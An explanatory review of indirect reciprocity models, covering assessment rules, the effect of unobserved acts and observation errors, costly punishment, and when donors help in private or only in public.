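# Public and private observation of donations in the evolution of cooperation by indirect reciprocity

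## The donation game, reputation and the stability of a strategy

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation: people help those who are known for helping others, so a person who helps a stranger today may get help from a different stranger next month. For example, a driver might find someone whose car has slid into a ditch. Pulling it out would take the driver half an hour and save the other person most of an evening. The two live far apart and will not meet again, so the other person will never return the favour. On a market day, the neighbours along the road see what the driver does and talk about it. Late at night, probably nobody is there to see, though someone at a lit window might. Evolutionary game theory is used to study whether the driver benefits from stopping, and whether the answer differs between the market day and the night. It treats ways of behaving as strategies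 that spread when they do well and die out when they do badly. Most of the theory deals with acts that everyone hears about, as on the market day, and the theory of acts that few or no people see builds on it.

### The game and the two kinds of reciprocity

The donation game reduces the driver's choice to two numbers. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a personal cost c, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither of them gains or loses anything. Researchers call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection".

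If two people play once and nobody else will hear of it, the donor gets −c by helping and 0 by refusing, and so refuses. Both people still refuse if they are donors at the same time. Two helpers get b − c each, two refusers get 0, and a refuser who meets a helper gets b while the helper gets −c. Refusing is therefore better by c whatever the other person does, although both people would do better if both helped than if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the conditions under which people can still cooperate usually set a minimum for the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c.

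Repeated interaction is one way to sustain cooperation. Under direct reciprocity, the same two people meet again, and someone who was refused help can refuse in return. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe indirect reciprocity as a return from a third person, who relies on the experience of others rather than their own. Modellers exclude direct reciprocity by assuming a population so large that no pair meets twice. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, make that assumption in their model of watched and unwatched donations.

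A community can punish cheats without using reputation. For example, everyone could help until somebody refuses to help them, and then never help anyone again. But Nowak and Sigmund point out that this policy reaches the original wrongdoer only after many rounds, harms many innocent people in the meantime, and lets one mistake disrupt the whole community. Retaliation has to be directed at the right person, which requires information about individuals.

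### Acting and judging

The simplest form of that information is a label, good or bad, on each member of the population. The standard model assumes that everyone agrees on the labels, which is called public assessment. Cases where opinions differ are a separate, hard problem. Donors use an action rule to decide when to help, given the labels, and observers use an assessment rule to decide which label to give the donor afterwards. The most important action rule is the discriminating one, under which donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

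Assessment rules differ in how much an observer needs to know. A first-order rule considers only whether the donor helped, a second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's reputation before the act. There are 4 possible first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. There are also 16 action rules that may depend on both people's reputations, which gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. Sigmund (2015) remarks in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that most of these combinations are nonsensical.

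Four rules come up often, and *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) defines them side by side. Under all four, a donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, and one who refuses becomes bad. The rules differ in the reputation they assign to a donor whose recipient is bad.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
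|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging (Kandori) | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Image scoring is first-order because the recipient's label does not affect the verdict; the other three rules are second-order. The names vary between sources. Sigmund writes MILD for Simple Standing and STERN for Stern Judging, and the rules that Nowak and Sigmund list as "Standing" and "Judging" are third-order rules related to the ones in the table.

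### What it takes for a strategy to last

A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative earns less and so cannot spread. In models with public assessment, the alternative is a different action rule under the same assessment rule, because a few players who deviate can change their own behavior but not how everyone else judges them.

The stability of a strategy depends on the value of a good reputation, v, which is the expected future gain from being good now instead of bad. If nobody ever helps anyone, people receive nothing whether their reputation is good or bad, so v is zero. A lone helper loses c each time and gets nothing in return. Unconditional defection is therefore always stable, whatever the assessment rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues found it stable under all 256 rules they examined.

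Satisfying a stability condition for a cooperative strategy therefore means only that cooperation can persist once it is common. It doesn't explain how cooperation became common. When defectors compete with discriminators under image scoring, the outcome depends on the starting mix. The equations of Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, imply that if lives are long and everybody knows everybody's last act, discriminators win when their share of the population exceeds c/b, which is one in ten if the benefit is ten times the cost.

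### The scoring dilemma

That contest makes image scoring look better than it is, because it leaves out people who help everybody. When a discriminator meets a bad recipient, the action rule prescribes refusal, but observers who use image scoring see only the refusal and call the discriminator bad. Nowak and Sigmund noted in 1998 that discriminators who punish low scorers lower their own scores. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, adds that people who protect their scores by giving to defectors as well gradually undermine cooperation.

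Ohtsuki and colleagues show with a short calculation that discriminating cannot be an ESS under image scoring, whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio. Helping costs c and secures a good reputation worth v, and both amounts are the same whether the recipient is good or bad. Helping everyone is therefore best if v exceeds c, and helping no one is best if v is below c, so discriminating is never the best strategy.

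When everyone else discriminates and all acts are visible, v equals b, because a good label brings its owner one extra donation on average. A label lasts until its owner next acts as a donor, and a player equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round will be a recipient once, on average, before then. Since b is larger than c, a player under image scoring gains by deviating to help recipients with bad labels too.

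Nowak and Sigmund simulated this over many generations. Each of 100 players had a score, which rose by one with each donation and fell by one with each refusal. Each player also had a threshold, and helped only recipients whose score was at least that high. The benefit was ten times the cost. In each generation 125 random pairs met, and players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, the most discriminating of the cooperative strategies. But when they added a small rate of mutation, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers then multiplied by chance among the discriminators, and defectors spread again by exploiting the helpers.

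Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) concluded in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once people make errors. Some later results appear more favourable to image scoring, usually because they restrict what donors may do. In a simulation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents under image scoring can learn to help good recipients, but the set-up requires them to refuse bad ones, which removes the choice that makes image scoring unstable.

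### Justified refusal and the leading eight

The remedy is to stop blaming people for refusing to help bad recipients. The economist Robert Sugden proposed this in 1986 and called it "standing". As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone who is also in good standing, but not by failing to help anyone else. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both have this feature. A discriminator who meets a good recipient now gives up c to keep a good reputation worth b, and one who meets a bad recipient keeps that reputation by refusing, at no cost. Discriminating is the better choice in both cases as long as b is larger than c.

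To tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, an observer must know what the recipient had done. Judging that requires knowing whom the recipient had met, and so on back through earlier interactions. Nowak and Sigmund call this the problem with the whole concept of justified defection. Under public assessment, everyone shares a label that summarizes each player's history, so observers don't have to trace it themselves.

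In the mid-2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of action and third-order assessment rules. Only eight assessment rules, now called the "leading eight", gave both a high level of cooperation and evolutionary stability, each with its own matching action rule. Under all eight, it is good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The three remaining cases are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient. The donor can be judged good or bad in each case, which gives the eight rules. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only second-order rules among them. Sigmund cautions that stability here means that no other action rule can invade, but a rival assessment rule might.

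### The exact conditions

Ohtsuki and Iwasa found the eight by enumeration, looking for near-complete cooperation with rare errors. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, replaced the search with a formula that holds for any error rate and any level of cooperation. Write R(X, Y, act) for the probability that observers call a donor good, when the donor had reputation X, the recipient had reputation Y, and the donor helped or refused. An action rule is an ESS if and only if, for each of the four combinations of X and Y,

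[R(X, Y, help) − R(X, Y, refuse)] × v > c wherever the rule prescribes helping,

[R(X, Y, help) − R(X, Y, refuse)] × v < c wherever it prescribes refusing.

The left side is the future benefit that helping brings the donor through reputation, and the right side is the immediate cost of helping. Unconditional defection satisfies the condition because v is zero, which is less than c. For the discriminating rule, the bracket should be large when the recipient is good and small when the recipient is bad. Without errors, it equals 1 for good recipients under all four rules in the table. For bad recipients, it equals 1 under image scoring (the scoring dilemma), 0 under Simple Standing and Shunning, and −1 under Stern Judging.

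Shunning therefore passes the stability test, but it is not one of the leading eight because it does not sustain full cooperation. While everyone discriminates, Shunning and image scoring assign the same labels. Under both, donors who meet a good recipient help and become good, while those who meet a bad recipient refuse and become bad, so a bad reputation spreads from recipient to donor. In the equation that Glynatsi and colleagues use for the share of good people, any rate of random labelling mistakes, however small, lowers that share to one half, and half of all donations fail. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the share of bad people stays equal to the error rate.

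Errors also raise the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, required for stable cooperation. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, discriminating is stable under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging when b/c exceeds 1/(1 − 2μ), which is 1.25 for an error rate of one in ten. The shared threshold is a little surprising, since Stern Judging has usually done better in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it may do better because departing from the discriminating rule lowers a player's payoff more, on average, than it does under Simple Standing.

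By their calculations, a different member of the eight tolerates errors best. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) named this rule "Staying". Under it, observers leave the donor's label unchanged when the recipient is bad. A bad label then takes longer to lose, so a good one is worth more than b and people have more reason to protect it.

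In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) went beyond the donation game and tested 1,048,576 pairs of action and assessment rules in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games (where the best response to a defector is to cooperate) and stag hunts (where each player does best by matching the other). In every pair that was both highly cooperative and highly stable, observers judged people good exactly when they acted as the action rule prescribes. Of the leading eight, only Stern Judging and a third-order rule, Consistent Standing, meet this condition. Simple Standing fails because its observers approve of helping a bad recipient, which its own action rule forbids. In stag hunts, unconditional cooperators can invade it. The six that don't meet the condition are still stable in the donation game for any b larger than c when errors are rare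 enough.

Peña and colleagues liken this match between judging and acting to an absence of hypocrisy. A more familiar kind of hypocrite stops for a stranded car when others are watching and drives past when nobody is. The stability conditions above leave out this behaviour because they assume that every act becomes known. If some acts go unseen, an unseen refusal does not harm the donor's reputation, which favours the hypocrite. But an unseen donation does not repair a bad reputation either, so bad reputations last longer, much as they do under Staying. It also matters exactly what people fail to learn. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares two models of limited information that look nearly alike and finds that they give qualitatively different conditions for stable cooperation. When some donations go unseen, and donors can tell which ones,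 how large must b/c be for donors to benefit from helping even when nobody is watching?

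## Unobserved acts, unknown recipients and mistaken observers

Suppose for now that donors cannot tell whether they are being watched, so that there is only one kind of donation game. Information can still be missing or wrong. On a dark road there may be nobody to see whether the driver stops, in which case the neighbours' opinion of the driver does not change. The driver may not recognise the person in the ditch, and so may not know whether that person's reputation is good or bad. Or a neighbour may see the car slow down near the ditch and wrongly conclude that the driver helped.

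A single probability that information gets through would hide large differences between these cases. The minimum benefit-to-cost ratio for stable cooperation can still be 1 if four acts in five go unseen, but it is 5 if donors fail to recognise four recipients in five or if observers mistake four refusals in five for help.

### Donors who do not recognise the recipient

Let k be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that discriminators help anyone they know nothing about. A person with a good reputation then gets help from every donor. A person with a bad reputation gets help only from the donors who do not recognise them, a share of 1 − k. A good label therefore brings its owner an extra kb for each turn as a recipient, instead of b. A label still covers one such turn on average, so the value of a good reputation v is kb. Helping pays if kb exceeds c,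 or

b/c > 1/k.

In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund found that discriminators can withstand defectors under image scoring only if the probability that a donor recognises the recipient exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit. If donors recognise one recipient in five, the benefit must be more than five times the cost. Nowak and Sigmund compared this condition with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

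Nowak and Sigmund found that selection supports the assumption that discriminators help strangers. They let two types of discriminator compete, one more inclined than the other to help a recipient about whom nothing is known. The more trusting type loses c more often at the start, but it also starts with a good label more often, which the other discriminators then reward. Once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, the more trusting type spreads until discriminators help every stranger.

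The 1/k condition also assumes that players live long enough to receive help in return. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, and another round follows with probability w. A donor can therefore expect w/(2 − w) turns as a recipient before the next turn as a donor, which is less than one. Helping is worthwhile if kb × w/(2 − w) exceeds c, which means that the average number of rounds in a life must exceed (kb + c)/(kb − c). With a benefit ten times the cost, this average must exceed about 1.2 if donors recognise everybody, 3 if they recognise one recipient in five, and 21 if k is 0.11, which is just above the limit of 0.1 where no life is long enough.

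A similar condition holds for agents that learn from their own rewards instead of reproducing. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, where agents have to refuse bad recipients, discriminating is stable under image scoring if γk exceeds c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives the next round's payoff relative to the present one and k is the fraction of recipients it recognises. If an agent gives the next round half the weight of the present one and recognises half of all recipients, the benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost.

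Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations in which about ten randomly chosen players saw each act, whatever the size of the group. The benefit was again ten times the cost. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. These figures combine several effects of partial observation. Players who missed an act kept an outdated score for the donor, players gave a score of zero to anyone they had never observed, and players came to disagree about scores.

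In another variant, players could stop helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy stopped at a score of 1 when everyone saw every interaction, but at 4 in groups of 20 with about ten onlookers, where players built up a reserve because their help might go unseen.

### Observers who do not recognise the recipient either

Second-order assessment rules require observers to know the recipient's reputation, but an observer, like the donor, may not know it. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) therefore let donors and observers label a recipient "unknown" as well as good or bad. With three labels, a donor's action rule has three entries and an assessment rule has six, giving 8 × 64 = 512 combinations. They searched all of these for combinations that are stable and lead to nearly full cooperation when labelling mistakes are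 rare.

In the simpler version of their model, donor and observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both lack it. The only action rule that passed the test was to help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. This is the trusting discriminator, which Nowak and Sigmund had reached in a different way. Three assessment rules support it, extending Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning so that helping an unknown recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The condition is again b/c > 1/k.

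Shunning is a surprising member of this list because, with full information, it lets bad labels spread until half of all donations fail. This problem disappears when some recipients are unknown, because a donor who meets one can help and become good. A bad label then no longer passes endlessly from each recipient to the next donor.

Cooperation is harder when donor and observer get their information independently. A donor may refuse to help a recipient they know is bad, while the observer does not recognise the recipient and sees only the refusal. If observers treat such refusals with suspicion, the donor gets a bad label for a justified refusal, and the scoring dilemma returns. Under the suspicious version of Simple Standing, helping a bad recipient improves the donor's label whenever the observer does not recognise the recipient, which has probability 1 − k. Refusal is the better choice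 only if (1 − k) × kb is less than c. The benefit-to-cost ratio must therefore lie between 1/k and 1/(k(1 − k)), or between 2 and 4 if k is one half. Above the upper limit, a good label is so valuable that people protect it by helping everybody, even recipients they know are bad.

Observers can avoid this by being trustful, which here means calling donors good whatever they do to an unknown recipient. This removes the upper limit, but donors who selfishly refuse to help also escape blame whenever the observer does not recognise the recipient, so the lower limit rises from 1/k to 1/k². Nakamura and Masuda describe a trade-off in which trustful rules give higher payoffs where they are stable, while suspicious rules remain stable when people know less.

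The gap between the ratios at which suspicious and trustful rules work can be wide. If k is 0.2, the suspicious version of Simple Standing works for benefit-to-cost ratios between 5 and 6.25, the suspicious version of Stern Judging for ratios between 5 and about 8.3, and the trustful rules only above 25. The one other rule the search found, which gives donors a reason to help only when observers don't recognise the recipient, does not fill this gap. A benefit ten times the cost is therefore too large for the suspicious rules and too small for the trustful ones, although it would be more than enough if donor and observer always had the same information. The 1/k condition is a best case that holds when the people who judge a donor know exactly what the donor knew.

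### Acts that nobody sees

Kim and Murase show in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that the same penalty does not apply when observers miss the act itself. They assume that an unseen act leaves the donor's label unchanged, and under this assumption the threshold does not depend on the probability that observers see an act.

Under full observation, a donor who helps a good recipient gives up c and secures a label worth b. When observers see each act only with probability s, a label lasts until they next see its owner act as a donor, which takes 1/s turns on average instead of one. During that time the owner also has 1/s turns as a recipient, and a good label brings an extra b in each, so the label's value v rises from b to b/s. But the donor's present act affects the label only if somebody sees it. The expected gain from helping is therefore s × b/s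 = b, which exceeds the donor's loss as long as b is larger than c.

If helping costs 1, the benefit is 3 and s = 0.2, a label lasts for an average of five turns as a donor. A good label therefore brings five extra donations, worth 15 in total. A donor who helps has a one-in-five chance of being observed, so helping brings 3 on average. With full observation, helping would always bring 3. The driver on the dark road has the same reason to stop in both cases, provided the driver cannot tell whether the act is being observed.

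The level of cooperation does not change either. Movement between good and bad slows by the same factor s in both directions, so the shares of good and bad people settle at the same values as before, only later. Kim and Murase prove that the result extends to third-order rules. The stability condition of Glynatsi and colleagues depends on the difference between the verdict on helping and the verdict on refusing. An unseen act preserves the old label in both cases, so its contribution cancels, leaving the original difference multiplied by s, while v has grown by a factor of 1/s.

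The cancellation holds only if the probability s is the same in every game. If watched and unwatched games are mixed and donors can tell them apart, a donor in an unwatched game weighs the low chance of discovery there against a label whose lifetime depends on both kinds of game. The cancellation also requires everyone to share one opinion of each person, so it fails when observers disagree because they saw different acts.

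Long lives are necessary too. Kim and Murase assume that players go on playing indefinitely, and they warn that people who leave early may have no reason to cooperate once they have a bad label, because they may never get a chance to improve it. The calculation for short lives gives the size of the effect. Let m be the number of watched turns as a donor that a player can still expect. Helping pays if

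b/c > 1 + 1/m.

A driver who expects to come across 50 more stranded cars, and to be watched at one in five of them, has m = 10 and needs a ratio above 1.1. If the driver expects only five more cars, m is 1 and the ratio must exceed 2. With somebody watching every time, it would only have to exceed 1.2. Infrequent observation is therefore a much more serious obstacle for people who are passing through than for permanent residents.

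### Old reputations

One objection is that people don't keep an opinion forever. If nobody has observed the driver's behaviour in years, the neighbours are more likely to say they don't know than to repeat an old verdict. Kim and Murase concede that treating such a person as unknown would be more realistic.

The objection is central to the result because only the persistence of labels separates this model from the one with the 1/k condition. Kim and Murase point out that, for second-order rules, failing to recognise a recipient with probability 1 − k is mathematically the same as replacing that person's label with "unknown" with probability 1 − k after each turn as a donor. Missing information therefore erases the label in the model with the 1/k condition but leaves it unchanged in this one.

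Real communities are probably somewhere in between, and the intermediate case is easy to work out. Suppose that each unseen turn as a donor erases the label with probability f, and that people help those whose label they have lost. A good person loses nothing by this, since unknown recipients get help anyway. A bad person gets an amnesty. Bad labels now last for 1/(s + f(1 − s)) turns instead of 1/s, and the condition becomes

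b/c > 1 + f(1 − s)/s.

At an observation rate of s = 0.2, the threshold is 1 if labels never fade, 1.4 if one unseen turn in ten erases them, 3 if half do, and 5 if all do. One-in-ten forgetting therefore does little damage at this rate, but at s = 0.05 it raises the threshold to 2.9. The cancellation is thus least reliable when observation is rarest, which is when it would matter most.

How quickly labels fade depends on how people keep them. Nakamura and Masuda contrast online marketplaces, where a central authority maintains everyone's reputation, with gossip, whose accuracy and reach are limited outside small populations. The assumption that labels are permanent is reasonable for a website, where a rating stays until the next one arrives, but doubtful for villagers who rely on memory.

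Donors can still have reason to act on an old label that no longer predicts its owner's behaviour. When everyone follows the same action rule, even new labels don't predict behaviour, because people with bad labels got them through a mistake and would help a good recipient as readily as anyone else. Refusing to help someone with an old bad label saves the donor c and, under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, preserves the donor's good reputation, whereas a donor who helped would lose c and gain nothing. A community could therefore keep acting on outdated labels indefinitely. The stronger objection is that people may not remember them.

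### Mistakes about what happened

An observer who was present can still mistake what happened. Suppose that observers always recognise help but mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, perhaps because the donor disguised the refusal. Helping then changes the label with probability 1 − ε instead of 1, so the threshold rises to 1/(1 − ε).

As with unseen acts, a refusal often goes unpunished, but the effect on v is different. When nobody sees an act, the donor's label stays the same, so labels last longer. When an observer mistakes a refusal for help, the donor gets a new good label, as if the act had been a donation. Labels are then replaced as often as before, a good one is still worth only b, and nothing makes up for the weaker link between acts and verdicts. For the same reason, a person can clear a bad label with a refusal that looks like help, but not with an unseen refusal.

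Donors can also fail to carry out what they intended. The driver may stop and find that the tow rope is missing. If intended help fails with probability e, the donor's expected cost and the recipient's expected benefit both fall by the factor 1 − e, and these changes cancel. But intending to help now secures a good label less often, which raises the threshold to 1/(1 − e). Glynatsi and colleagues combine these errors with the probability μ that observers assign the wrong label, and obtain for Stern Judging

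b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)).

Kim and Murase give the same formula for Simple Standing. If all three error rates are one in ten, b/c must exceed about 1.54.

The two rules share this threshold, but Stern Judging produces less cooperation when refusals are easy to disguise as help. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, points out that a justified refusal can also pass for help. This is harmless under Simple Standing, where helping a bad recipient is good as well, but it earns the donor a bad label under Stern Judging. With a labelling error of 5% and four in five refusals passing for help, Murase's formulas give a cooperation rate of 95% under Simple Standing and 82% under Stern Judging.

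Kim and Murase compare five kinds of inaccuracy, each on its own. The last column of the table shows whether it helps to punish bad recipients in addition to refusing them donations.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the label | Minimum b/c | Does costly punishment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act | Stays as it was | 1 | Not needed |
| Donor and observer don't know the recipient's reputation | Counts as "unknown" | 1/k | Yes |
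| Observers assign the wrong label | Flips with probability μ | 1/(1 − 2μ) | No |
| Intended help fails | Reflects the failure | 1/(1 − e) | No |
| A refusal passes for help | Reflects help that never happened | 1/(1 − ε) | Yes |

### Punishing recipients with a bad reputation

Costly punishment gives donors a third option besides helping or refusing. A donor can give up α to make the recipient lose β, for example by spending an evening warning others not to do business with them. If donors punish bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them, a recipient with a good label avoids the loss β as well as receiving the benefit b.

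When donors often don't know the recipient's reputation, the best policy of this kind is to help good and unknown recipients and punish those known to be bad. A good reputation is then worth k(b + β). That amount has to exceed c, or people will not help. It also has to exceed α, because punishing is itself a cost that donors would rather avoid, and they bear it only to keep their own good label. The condition is

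k(b + β) > max{c, α}.

Suppose that donors recognise one recipient in five, that punishing costs half as much as helping, and that it inflicts a loss of four times the cost of helping. Punishment then lowers the threshold that b/c has to exceed from 5 to 1. It hardly reduces the community's payoff, because when labelling mistakes are rare, few people are bad and donors seldom have to punish. Kim and Murase liken the policy to the legal principle that people are innocent until proven guilty.

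Punishment can reduce average payoffs when observers often assign the wrong label. It still makes cooperation stable at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, but donors reduce their own payoffs to harm the many people wrongly labelled bad. Murase gives the average payoff as (1 − μ)(b − c) without punishment and (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β) with it. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2, the same punishment as before and an error rate of 30%, discriminating without punishment is unstable because the benefit would have to be more than 2.5 times the cost. Adding punishment makes discriminating stable, but the average payoff is −0.65, lower than the 0 everyone would get if nobody ever helped or punished anyone.

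Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak concluded in 2009 that, when labels are sometimes wrongly assigned, costly punishment is worthwhile only in a narrow range of conditions. Murase agrees, but finds a much wider range when observers mistake refusals for help. This mistake gives undeserved good labels to people who refused, while those who helped keep the good labels they earned. Few people are labelled bad, so punishment is rare, but the small risk of a heavy loss deters people from refusing in the hope that it will pass for help. Kim and Murase conclude more generally that punishment is useful when missing information lets selfish people escape blame, and harmful when it gets helpful people blamed.

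Murase leaves open how punishment and the rules that approve of it could have arisen together, but suggests that they may have done so where watching others was costly and error-prone.

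## How the shares of public and private games set the conditions for cooperation

A donor may know whether anyone is likely to be watching, just as a driver usually knows whether it is market day or the middle of the night. Such a donor can help where people are watching and refuse where they probably are not, so the rate of observation matters. Ohtsuki and colleagues built their 2015 model to find out when this selectivity benefits the donor.

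### Two kinds of occasion

Each game in their model is public with probability p and private with probability 1 − p. Observers see every public game and update the donor's label afterwards. They see a private game only with probability q, and if they miss it the donor keeps the old label. The chance that they see a randomly chosen game is therefore

q̄ = p + (1 − p)q.

If half of all games are public and observers see one private game in five, q̄ is 0.6. The rest of the model is standard, with random pairs and public assessment. Selection is much slower than the games, so the share of good labels settles before strategies start to spread or die out.

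Donors know whether each game is public or private, so an action rule has four entries, one for each combination of game type and recipient reputation, which gives 16 possible rules. Ohtsuki and colleagues write each rule as four letters, with C for helping and D for refusing. The first two letters cover good and bad recipients in public, and the last two cover good and bad recipients in private. Honest donors follow CDCD, helping good recipients and refusing bad ones in both types of game. Hypocritical donors follow CDDD, doing the same in public but helping nobody in private. DDDD is unconditional defection, which is stable in this model as in others.

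Observers can also judge public and private games by different rules. Suppose first that they judge each by Simple Standing or Stern Judging, which both give donors a reason to help good recipients and no reason to help bad ones.

The thresholds for b/c in this model come from Ohtsuki and colleagues. The numerical examples, the mixed populations and the case of donors who cannot tell public games from private ones are further calculations from the same assumptions.

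### When private help pays

Suppose that everybody is honest. As with a single observation rate, a good label brings its owner an extra b per turn as a recipient for as long as it lasts, which is now 1/q̄ turns on average. The value of a good reputation is therefore

v = b/q̄.

Now a donor with a good label meets a good recipient in private. Helping costs c. Refusing saves c, but with probability q somebody finds out, and the donor then goes without help until observers see a better act. The expected loss from refusing is qv, or qb/q̄. Private help pays if this exceeds c, which means that

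b/c > q̄/q.

Helping in public is worthwhile whenever b > c, because it guarantees a label worth b/q̄, which is at least b since q̄ is at most 1. Whether an honest population is stable therefore depends on what its members do in private.

For example, let helping cost 1 and bring a benefit of 3, and let observers see one private game in five. If a quarter of all games are public, the average chance that a game is observed, q̄, is 0.4, and a good label is worth 7.5. Private help then returns 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, which is more than its cost. If 60% of games are public, q̄ is 0.68, the label is worth about 4.4, and private help returns only 0.88, so the donor does better not to help in private.

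Following a single hypocrite through an honest population gives the same threshold. Observers see the hypocrite refuse a good recipient in (1 − p)q of its turns as a donor, and they see it act at all in q̄ of them. The hypocrite therefore has a bad label (1 − p)q/q̄ of the time, which is one sixth when half the games are public and observers see one private game in five. At a benefit of 3, the hypocrite loses 0.5 per turn as a recipient and saves 0.5 per turn as a donor, because half of its donor turns are private. The loss equals the saving because 3 is the honesty threshold for these values.

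### Why more public games make private honesty harder

The threshold can also take the form

q̄/q = (1 − p) + p/q.

The threshold is an average of 1 and 1/q, weighted by the shares of private and public games. Since 1/q is larger than 1, the threshold rises with the share of public games. At q = 0.2, it is 1.4 if 10% of games are public, 3 if 50% are, and 4.6 if 90% are.

Although a community with more public games observes its members more closely, the additional public games don't change the chance that a private refusal is seen, which is always q. They do shorten the time that the resulting bad label lasts. A player who is seen refusing keeps the label until someone sees them donate. When public games are rare, most chances to repair it come in private games, where a donation will probably go unseen if q is low. When most games are public, the player can usually repair it on the next turn.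 At q = 0.2, a bad label lasts 3.6 turns on average when one game in ten is public, but only 1.1 turns when nine in ten are.

Public games affect the honesty threshold in the same way as forgetting. The threshold is 1 + p(1 − q)/q, which has the same form as the threshold for fading labels, 1 + f(1 − s)/s. The public share p replaces the rate of forgetting f, and q replaces s. The forms match because in both cases something other than a private observation ends the bad label early.

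Raising either q or p increases the overall observation rate q̄, but the two have opposite effects on honest donors. Lighting the night road raises q, which lowers the honesty threshold, while holding more markets raises p, which raises the threshold. If a community moved more of its dealings into public, the help lost in private could exceed the help gained in public.

### How likely discovery has to be

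For a given benefit-to-cost ratio, the same condition sets a minimum for q:

q > p/(p + b/c − 1).

Suppose that pulling out the car takes half an hour and saves the other person three hours, so that b/c is 6. If half of all stranded cars turn up on market days, the driver should stop at night when the chance of discovery is more than one in eleven. If nine in ten do, the chance has to exceed about 15%. This threshold rises toward c/b, here one in six, as the share of cars stranded on market days, p, approaches 1. Honesty is therefore stable for any mix of public and private occasions if observers see more than a fraction c/b of private acts.

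Ohtsuki and colleagues draw from this the testable prediction that people will withhold private help where discovery is unlikely and private games are also rare. Rare discovery alone is not enough, because if almost all games are private, a bad label is very hard to lose and even a small q can sustain honesty. Simulations in *Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* (2023), which use the same p and q but let assessment rules evolve too, also produced private help only once q was high enough.

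The 1/k condition sets the same limit for the probability of recognising a recipient. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that their condition is easier to satisfy, because a bad label stays in place when an act goes unseen. This advantage disappears as p approaches 1, because observers then replace labels after nearly every turn. A player seen refusing loses only one donation, and the threshold approaches 1/q.

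It also disappears if people forget. If each unseen turn erases a donor's label with probability f, the honesty threshold becomes (q̄ + f(1 − q̄))/q. With half the games public and q at 0.2, the threshold rises from 3 without forgetting to 3.2 if one unseen turn in ten erases a label, 4 if half do, and 5 if all do. Forgetting raises the threshold less here than when all games are private, because public games already make labels short-lived.

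Short lives also raise the honesty threshold, by 1/(qD) for a player who can expect D more turns as a donor. In the same community, this adds 0.1 for someone who will come across 50 more stranded cars and 1 for someone who will come across five. Labelling mistakes matter less at realistic rates. An error rate of 3%, which Ohtsuki and colleagues use in their simulations, raises the threshold by about 6%.

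The honest strategy is stable only where the chance of discovery is high enough for private help to bring the donor a net benefit on average, so honest donors are also doing what is best for themselves. Ohtsuki and colleagues offer this as a more cynical alternative to the reading that honest donors have higher morals than hypocrites because they behave properly whether or not anyone sees them. The model cannot distinguish between the two readings, since it describes only what donors do.

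### When hypocrisy pays

Ohtsuki and colleagues put the reasoning behind the remaining thresholds in a supplement, but one can reconstruct it with the same two steps, first finding the value of a good label in a population that already follows the strategy and then checking the least worthwhile act.

In a population of hypocrites, a good label brings help only in public games, which are a share p of its owner's turns as a recipient. Observers replace labels as often as before, so v falls to pb/q̄. Public help pays if this exceeds c, which requires

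b/c > q̄/p.

The threshold for hypocrisy is 1 + q(1 − p)/p, which is the honesty threshold with p and q exchanged. It falls as the public share p rises. At q = 0.2, it is 2.8 if one game in ten is public, 1.2 if half are, and 1.02 if nine in ten are. Honesty therefore has the lower threshold when q is larger than p, and hypocrisy does when p is larger.

Better observation of private games makes hypocrisy harder to sustain, even though hypocrites never help anyone in private. Each sighting in a private game replaces the label that the donor earned in public, so the good reputation earned by helping in public lasts for less time. If observers never saw private games, the threshold would be 1. Hypocrites would then follow the ordinary rules of indirect reciprocity in public games, and private games would not affect anyone's reputation.

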